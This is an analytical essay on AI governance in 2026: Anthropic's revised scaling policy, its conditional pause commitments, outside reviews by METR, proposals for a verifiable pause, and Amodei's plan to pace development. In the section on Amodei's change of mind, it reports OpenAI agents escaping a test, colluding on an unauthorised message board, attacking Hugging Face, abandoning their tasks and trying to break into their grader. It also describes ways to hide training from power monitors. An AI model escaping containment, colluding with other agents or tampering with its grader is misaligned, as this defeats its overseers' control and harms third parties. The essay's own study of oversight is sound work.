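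The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of what others did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still committed to keeping its existing ASL-3 protections on its own. Security good enough to stop most theft by foreign states became a recommendation for the industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

Under the old policy, once a model could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy also replaced this threshold with a higher one. The timing looks bad, but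 Anthropic had little to gain by escaping the requirement, since it had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that included much of the same material.

In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic calls public targets rather than hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic can still go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company.

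This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic signed in Seoul. Version 2.2 was supposed to help satisfy the Seoul commitments, under which a company promises to stop if it can't keep a model's risks below its thresholds, whatever other companies are doing. Anthropic could reply that the commitments let each signatory define its own thresholds, and that it has redefined them. That may be right, but nobody has the authority to decide whether it is.

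### Was it ever a commitment?

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, which might have pushed governments to act, whereas admitting in a report that the risk is too high and then justifying a release would not have the same effect. And they feared that the companies that had copied Anthropic's policy would now feel free to weaken theirs.

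They became more positive after studying the details. In their view Anthropic had three options:

- Keep the pledge and actually pause when necessary. Anthropic would fall behind and, it believes, lose its ability to do safety research.
- Keep the pledge and use the exception. Anthropic would then be tempted to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't.
- Drop the pledge, explain why, and offer something else instead.

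Williams and Freund prefer the last of these, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. No other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. The change worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If they were right, the world lost little in February 2026, but the public had been relying on a misleading promise for more than two years.

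Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, has defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he accepts that the biggest change in the policy is the move away from implied promises to pause. But he stresses how much effort the ASL-3 protections took, thinks the highest security standards aren't currently possible, and doesn't expect sufficient regulation. Anthropic also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

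Williams and Freund argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing for stronger regulation, and they think its efforts fall short of what its own argument implies. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability. Neither would be much of a burden, so competition doesn't really explain why Anthropic hasn't made them.

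Harsher critics say that a promise a company drops under pressure was never a commitment. Some complain that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding and failed to correct them. Others argue that the pledge was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The text of version 1.0 supports the second argument, since it included a plan for financing a pause and an explicit statement that other companies' dangerous models were not an excuse. For the period after October 2024, the critics who say Anthropic failed to correct people have the better case.

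The policy did change what companies did, so "never a commitment" goes a bit too far. Anthropic says the policy led it to build increasingly accurate filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of version 1.0. But Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable. It kept the promises it could afford but withdrew the potentially expensive one before anyone could see whether it would comply, and an international agreement would consist mostly of expensive promises.

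### Who could have penalised the change

In the deterrence condition p × F > G, the chance of detection p was 1, because Anthropic announced the rewrite itself and published its reasons. The penalty F was limited to lost trust among some people and perhaps a few lost customers or job applicants. No outsider could fine Anthropic, sue it for breach or order it to restore the old text. Under the policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

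In a much smaller lapse in 2024, Anthropic had already broken one of its own rules, investigated the breach itself and rewritten the rule. It was supposed to test its models every three months, and disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because tight deadlines led to rushed tests. That was a sensible reason, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting a lapse that outsiders might never have noticed.

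California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and all three drew on voluntary policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic addresses these requirements in a separate compliance document. Its board can change the voluntary policy at any time, but not the legal requirements. Shaping these laws is probably the most useful thing the voluntary frameworks have done for enforcement, although the laws require much less than the 2023 pledge did.

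### When Anthropic would still hold back

A set of conditional commitments remains from the pledge, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The latest text is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December.

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Models cross it if they become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase, and further acceleration is likely. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

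Anthropic would then have to work through roughly these steps:

1. Does it have a highly capable model, or will it have one imminently? If not, it hasn't promised any delay.
2. If it does, is there clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too? In that case Anthropic needs a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it has one. The promise ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
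3. If competitors are close, is there strong evidence that all those with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments that their own risks are contained? In that case Anthropic will match or exceed their overall safeguards, and will delay until it can.
4. If neither kind of evidence exists, the appendix doesn't require a delay. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

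A weaker promise applies at any level of capability. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Step 4 covers a close race in which at least one serious competitor is careless or secretive. Anthropic has promised nothing in this situation, which is the one that makes people want an international agreement. It may still choose to stop, as it showed by delaying a training run in late 2026 when the policy didn't require it, but competitors can't plan around a choice it hasn't made yet.

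Step 3 is hard to satisfy because it requires convincing evidence of safety from all relevant competitors. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Anthropic has four such competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of producing that evidence. The chance that all four do so is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and with six competitors it falls to about 26%. A Chinese developer close to the frontier would also count, so openness among the American companies might not be enough.

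Anthropic says it expects that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether a scenario applies, and will have to use its best judgment. It would need to know what its competitors have built but not released (step 2) and how well their safeguards work (step 3). Outsiders can hardly judge those safeguards from marketing material and selected test results.

If OpenAI and Google adopted the same appendix word for word, each company would be waiting for strong evidence about the others. They might all hold back or all race ahead, and either way they would all be keeping their promises. If the companies do prefer a joint slowdown, as in the more hopeful version of the payoff table, good verification could determine which of these happens. Anthropic says it intends to produce evidence of its own safety that others can read, which is useful because one company has to provide such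 evidence first.

### A threshold crossed, and one outside check

Anthropic may already have reached step 1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a prospectus that the company filed on 10 November 2026 for its planned public share sale. Anthropic stated there that it had met the automated-research threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. According to a report dated the day before, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met the threshold.

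The two documents are compatible, but they leave it unclear whether the appendix applies. It applies only if Anthropic has built the relevant model or will build it imminently, and the filing doesn't name a model or give a date. Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications. Even if step 1 applies, Anthropic would struggle to show that OpenAI and Google won't soon have a comparable model, or that every close competitor has its risks under control. So step 4, which requires no delay, seems the most likely outcome.

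The filing lends some support to Anthropic's argument about incentives. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required at least security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold without having to stop, and it did so before its current models had clearly crossed it. But the announcement was easier because it committed the company to less, mainly to security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of its reports. Anthropic disclosed the news in a securities filing, where the law penalises misleading statements, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

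Outsiders have started to check some of this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used a private version of Anthropic's August report and a lot of other non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold by then. According to Zinner, the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

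METR's review is real verification, and much better than anything that existed when Anthropic made its original pledge. It also shows how difficult verification would be under a binding agreement. With an estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2, an honest disagreement about measurement could decide whether a company had to stop. Anthropic supplied the data and had the right to redact non-public information from the published review, although METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

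The larger gap is that METR's review covered only Anthropic, whereas step 3 calls for evidence about every close competitor, which Anthropic can't make them provide. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, and has begun working with them. These evaluators could tell competitors more about Anthropic, but they can't supply the missing evidence about competitors. After closely reading the company's original October prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the evaluators were the only part of its plan for a slower pace that Anthropic would carry out alone.

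## Anthropic's June 2026 call for a verifiable pause, and the employees' statement

Most of Anthropic's remaining promises to hold back depend on evidence about its competitors that nobody can currently collect. On 4 June 2026 the company offered to help make collecting it possible. The offer came at the end of *When AI builds itself*, a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark for Anthropic's in-house research institute. Most of the report presents evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, which is why Favaro and Clark want the world to be able to pause AI development.

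### The evidence from inside the company

In May, Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model fully training its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the June report, Favaro and Clark wrote that the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said AI had roughly quadrupled their output, though Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower.

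Claude did best on experiments with a fixed goal. In one regular test, a model has to make the code that trains a small AI system run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is, so the 52-fold result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster.

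In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

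The evidence on judgment is weaker. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion was better than the researcher's 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

In November, the outside evaluator METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

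A doubling is much less than an eightfold increase in code, but the two are compatible. Favaro and Clark point to Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the whole. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster, the overall speedup is

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s).

If coding were 60% of the work of building a model (an invented share) and became eight times faster, the whole process would speed up only 2.1 times. Anthropic has already run into one such limit, because its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, accept that AI research is moving rapidly towards full automation, but find it less clear how much this will accelerate AI's capabilities.

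### What Anthropic offered and what it left to others

Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up. They didn't ask anyone to stop in June, although some news reports described their proposal as a call for an industry-wide pause. They thought a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions. Each lab would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The parties would also need to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

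Anthropic made three offers of its own:

- Its institute would do research, with others, and "take actions to help build the systems" that a credible slowdown requires.
- It would organise discussions with policymakers, researchers, civil society and other AI companies, and publish the results.
- Once such systems existed, Anthropic "expect[s]" that it would join its closest competitors in a verified slowdown or pause.

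Anthropic described the research as something it expected, not something it promised, and set no budget or deadline for it. It left to others everything that requires authority, such as choosing the judge, bringing in foreign developers and punishing developers that cheat. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai noted the proposal's "strict limitations", which seems fair.

Anthropic followed up in September with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives figures on how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded evaluators monitor these figures. The figures on computing power would probably matter most in a pause, because a developer that had really stopped would have to show that it was using its chips for something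 else.

### What a pause would have to cover

Favaro and Clark didn't list the activities that would stop. At least three seem necessary:

- Large training runs, in which a developer builds a new model using thousands of chips for months.
- Further training of existing models, for example by having a model attempt tasks and reinforcing what works. This can add a lot of capability with much less computing power.
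- Automated research, in which copies of an existing model invent and test better training methods. To an outsider, much of this looks like a customer using the model.

If a pause covered only large training runs, a developer could use it to improve old models and collect better methods, then jump ahead when it ended. But most research on verification deals with large runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on initial training, and warns that countries might later need to cover further training and everyday use as well.

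Even large training runs are hard to police. Favaro and Clark write that they are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Satellites can photograph a silo, which is a big, fixed structure with one purpose, but a training run happens inside a building that might equally be serving customers, often on the same chips. A cheat could also split the run between sites, and Scher and Thiergart worry that several groups of around 5,000 chips could work together as one. The trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy.

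Favaro and Clark also distinguish detecting a secret run from verifying a pause, which is harder. To verify a pause, an honest developer has to convince a suspicious rival that no such run exists anywhere. Like MIRI's draft, Scher and Thiergart would start by tracking chips from the factory, which they think is more reliable than searching for hidden data centres.

### Checking known data centres

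*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into smaller tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that an operator's chips did the work it declared, that its known data centres aren't also doing undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres.

Checking for undeclared work means accounting for how chips are used, and even nearly complete records could leave room for a serious violation. If a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips can account for 95% of their time, the missing 5% is equivalent to 500 chips running constantly. According to the estimate in MIRI's draft agreement, 16 such chips would need two years to reach the level of training that the draft bans outright. At that rate, 500 chips would need about 23 days.

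As in MIRI's draft, inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs, ideally on computers that both sides trust. They could also attach devices that copy the data passing between chips, or rely on security features inside the chips to log the chips' activity. Another idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 might keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside, fast enough for text but not for the much larger updates that chips exchange during training.

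Very few of the verification methods are ready. Baker and colleagues think that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of development, but point out that physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology.

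The most encouraging recent result comes from *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), which tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could reveal training. During a large training run, the chips all calculate at once, drawing a lot of power, and then exchange results, drawing less. This cycle repeats about once a second. Serving customers doesn't produce such a regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

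Kimpson and colleagues wrote software that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight ways they then tried to hide training, only varying the amount of work in each cycle enormously worked against the software. The strongest version of this method hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, training this way also took 93% to 267% more computing power to get the same result. The meter would therefore help meet the deterrence condition p × F > G by both raising the chance of detection p and reducing the gain G.

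But Kimpson and colleagues used simulated power data. Their simulated data centres also ran smaller training jobs in the background whether or not the operator was cheating, so the software only had to detect one dominant run, not all further training. Other work with a similar rhythm of power use can also set it off. Even at the stricter false-alarm rate of 0.1% that they used for a full day, monitoring 1,000 honest data centres would produce about one false alarm a day, so somebody would need the authority to inspect the flagged sites.

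### Hidden chips and small experiments

Inspectors can't meter a site they don't know about, and research that improves AI can need very little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers had worked out around half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size, and even MIRI's strict draft requires owners to declare only clusters of more than 16 H100s.

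Small secret laboratories would still need a large cluster at some point to test their ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail at full size. If inspectors monitored the large clusters, they could review the training code there for methods that nobody had published before the pause. This would catch a laboratory that used a monitored cluster, but not a state that had hidden a large one of its own.

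Scher lists 28 possible measures, from resident auditors to sting operations. He guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort spent on it to 1% to 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. AI systems that do research are easier to copy and hide than human researchers, but monitoring them closely raises fewer legal and ethical objections.

Verifying a pause also gets harder over time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years the follower would need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to notice and respond. In month 19, the monitoring needed to deter cheating starts to cost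 more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring were half as expensive, the agreement could last until about month 32. If it were twice as expensive, the agreement wouldn't be worth starting.

Gan's inputs are illustrative, so these dates aren't forecasts. But the basic mechanism is plausible, and it means developers could help a pause last longer by making monitoring cheaper.

### What developers can supply and what needs a state

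The division of labour looks roughly like this:

| Measure | What a developer can supply | What needs a state |
|---|---|---|
| Power meters and data taps | Access to its own sites, and real data for testing the devices | The right to install them at unwilling companies |
| Accounts of chip use | Logs, code and sample jobs to rerun | Penalties for false records, and a computing site that rival governments both trust |
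| Chip tracking | A list of its own chips | Customs records, and a duty on chipmakers to report sales |
| Reports from staff | Permission to speak to inspectors, and no gagging clauses | Rewards, legal protection and asylum |
| Resident auditors | Desks and access to its systems | A legal right to stay when the company wants them out |
| Searches for secret sites | Tips about rivals | Warrants, intelligence agencies and inspections abroad |

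Developers could supply some of what is needed now, at low cost. A frontier developer has the real power data that Kimpson and colleagues lacked. It could also host trials of new equipment, as Baker and colleagues suggest companies might do voluntarily. One hardware firm is already building a pilot system to rerun work on a rack of Nvidia chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, though the firm has an interest in the idea.

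Voluntary access has limits, even at a company that wants to cooperate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its November assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry for a company in a race, but a rival deciding whether to stop would want to see this evidence. An agreement would therefore need inspectors whom both sides trust with secrets, or technology that checks a claim without revealing the data behind it.

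State authority doesn't guarantee much either if governments are reluctant to use it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by employees of competing AI developers, came out on July 28. OpenAI had recently disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The signatories warned that automated research could push AI's capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

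The employees wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, but they didn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The website at one point listed 1,171 signatories, and Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, later put the total at 1,324. They included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Musk's xAI was missing. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an early count by Andrew Trask, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed.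 About a quarter of the first 1,134 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026).

The signatories made their comments "in a personal capacity", and a chief scientist's signature doesn't commit the company to do anything with its chips. The Decoder pointed out that the signatories also disagreed among themselves. The Next Web reported that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. But the statement's only request was to the US government, so endorsing it didn't require a company to do anything.

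The statement may still have been useful. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company, signed because he thought it helped to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. If developers race mainly because each expects the others to, it helps them to learn that senior people elsewhere want an alternative. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Frontier researchers are hard to replace, so they could put real pressure on their employers by refusing certain work, but the statement included no such threat.

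### Would states agree?

Gordon Goldstein thinks Anthropic was right to issue its June warning but understated how hard a pause would be. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026), published on the website of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, he lists five obstacles. Anthropic had acknowledged four of them: there is little time, training is easy to hide, verification has to cover every serious competitor, and somebody would have to control the chips that progress depends on. The fifth is China, a word he says never appears in the company's analysis of how to manage the transition. He expects China to take an interest in safeguards largely to reduce America's lead.

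Anthropic's report doesn't mention China, which is a serious weakness. Its condition that labs in several countries must stop presumably includes China, but the report doesn't explain why China would agree. The shortage of time is a better reason to start the technical work on verification early than to give up on it. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to deep and fairly quick cooperation, even between rivals. Something similar could happen after an AI disaster or near miss, and governments would then need verification methods that already worked.

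The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, is more hostile. It doubts that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI. It also argues that every state and company would have a strong incentive to break a pause, and that even with reliable detection of violations, nobody could enforce one against a large, powerful government. Its members had tried to promote a neutral international body for attributing cyberattacks, and learned that knowing what to build is easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

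This last point is probably the strongest objection to Anthropic's plan, which is mostly about knowing what to build. Some supporters of the technical work partly agree. Naci Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, doesn't expect governments to change their calculations just because verification is possible, but thinks that having it ready could be decisive if leaders come to see AI as an extreme risk.

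But the claim about enforcement is too strong. No court could force the United States or China to comply, but rival powers can deter each other without one. In Gan's model, if one country secretly advances its AI, the other resumes development as a penalty. This can work if the other country discovers the advance early enough. Companies can't deter a rival country on their governments' behalf, but they can make early discovery more likely.

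The group also warns that a working pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control" of computing worldwide. How accurate that warning is depends on what the pause covers. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips, which would leave nearly all computer users unaffected. The warning would be much more accurate if a pause also had to stop research done on eight chips.

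### Was it good for business?

Anthropic published its report while preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), reporting for Fortune the next day, mentioned the company's valuation of almost $1 trillion alongside its call for a pause. The report is also good advertising for Claude, because it describes how much Claude speeds up skilled work. Gizmodo later argued that calls for a slowdown let Anthropic and OpenAI look like "champions of safety" without taking any meaningful initiative, and that neither had offered concrete suggestions for enforcing a slowdown.

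Clark gave a different reason for publishing, telling Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "give people a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Axios, 2026). The report partly supports him, since it describes its own headline figure as an overstatement, which would be unusual in an advertisement. Telling future shareholders that the company might stop its main work is also an odd way to attract them. But the conditions for stopping were so far from being met that investors had little to fear.

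The offer, like Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter, is weak evidence of motive. A sincere company and a cynical one would behave differently once cooperation required sacrifices. Anthropic has given outsiders more access than it had to, which counts in its favour. It has also kept accelerating, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's findings with Amodei's calls to slow down. Continuing to accelerate doesn't prove bad faith when a company is still in a race.

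It is less clear that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a pause at all. In November he wrote that he still thought stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Yet Anthropic had said in June that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world. The two statements are easiest to reconcile if Anthropic values verification mainly as a way to slow development without stopping it.

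## The plan to pace AI development, September to December 2026

Amodei wants developers to keep training models but improve them more slowly, rather than pause. He first proposed this on 12 September 2026, and by that evening the leaders of three rival companies had endorsed it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three steps: outside evaluators inside every frontier developer, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The rest of the plan requires competitors or governments to act.

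### Why Amodei changed his mind

Amodei still thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had no good use for the time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He says that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like researching human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

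This is a fair point about alignment research, but the 2023 letter also asked for regulators, outside audits and a way to track computing power. Nobody needed stronger models to start on those, and Amodei's plan would be easier to carry out now if they existed.

He gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that since roughly the summer of 2026, he writes, AI has been advancing "drastically faster", mostly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The second is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. According to *Anthropic CEO 万字长文* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), at least 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack lasting several days. Some gave up on their own tasks to help the group, and some tried to break into the system that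 was grading them.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic and others have had milder incidents, and he wants every developer to act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to them.

On its own, the incident is mainly a reason for better containment and monitoring, which a developer can improve without anyone else's agreement. The case for slowing the whole industry depends more on recursive self-improvement. If models keep speeding up the development of their successors, a company that stops to fix its safeguards falls further behind each month, so it has more reason to want its rivals to stop too.

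### Three steps, and who has to take them

In the first step, developers would give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, including desks, badges and company computers. The evaluators would check that the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. They could publish their main findings without the company's editorial control. The company could redact reports for narrow reasons such as security or commercial secrets, but not to avoid embarrassment. Amodei wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors.

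He told CBS the next day that evaluators could also say what pace they could keep up with, which might help set a speed limit for the industry. 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* reports the interview for a Chinese financial news site.

Amodei cites banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because serious government penalties back them up. In the deterrence condition p × F > G, embedded evaluators raise the chance of detection p but do not change the penalty F. They are still worth having, since no penalty works without detection. But until a government acts, an evaluator who finds a violation can only publish it.

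The second step needs companies and at least one government. Frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. One method is a capability checkpoint. If a model proved able to escape common sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments for testing software, its developer would have to show it was well enough aligned before releasing it. Amodei also raised the possibility of limiting training computation, training methods and companies' internal use of AI for AI research, according to *Dario提全球AI限速三步计划！奥特曼马斯克第一时间支持* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网).

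Competitors who agree to slow down closely resemble a cartel, so the US government would at least have to grant a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Amodei would prefer the government to write the rules and apply them to every frontier developer. Those rules would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

Only governments can take the third step, in which the United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian states, above all China. Amodei describes four possible agreements in order of difficulty:

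| Agreement | Amodei's view | What the parties would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | May be achievable | Whether a state is using AI in a weapons programme |
| Common testing before release, for cyber, biological and alignment risks | Harder | Test results for each new model |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Hard, at the edge of what is possible | How developers use their own models from day to day |
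| Joint pause or very large slowdown | Close to unrealistic in the short term | That nobody is secretly training or improving models |

The ranking makes sense given how much a government could gain by cheating. A government gains little from helping terrorists make a pathogen that could also kill its own citizens, so banning such help requires only a modest penalty. Secretly continuing frontier development during a pause could bring a decisive lead, which is why Amodei thinks the incentive to cheat is too great.

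He compares the speed limit to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their nuclear missile launchers in the 1970s. Each side could count the other's launchers from space, but neither could count how often a model helps a researcher design an experiment. In one respect a speed limit might be harder to verify than a pause. Any large training run violates a pause, but under a speed limit inspectors have to distinguish permitted research from research that goes too fast. The speed limit is still more realistic, because there is less to gain from cheating.

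### How long democracies could slow down alone

Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down indefinitely while China continues. He thinks they can slow only by as much as American companies lead, because beyond that, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

Suppose the lead is L months, Chinese developers continue at full speed, and American developers slow to a fraction s of their normal pace. After t months the Americans have given up (1 − s) × t months of progress. China draws level when

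(1 − s) × t = L.

If American companies had a lead of 8 months (an invented figure) and worked at half speed, they would lose it after 16 months. In that time they would have made 8 months of normal progress, so the slowdown would have delayed dangerous models by 8 months. At three-quarters speed, the lead would last 32 months and they would make 24 months of progress, so the delay would again be 8 months. A gentler slowdown makes the lead last longer, but the total delay is never longer than the original lead.

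Estimates of the real lead are around this size. 新浪网 reports that in September the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, while Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. It puts the gaps at roughly 4 to 10 months. Scher and colleagues had earlier guessed six months. Both estimates are shorter than the year or two that Amodei wants.

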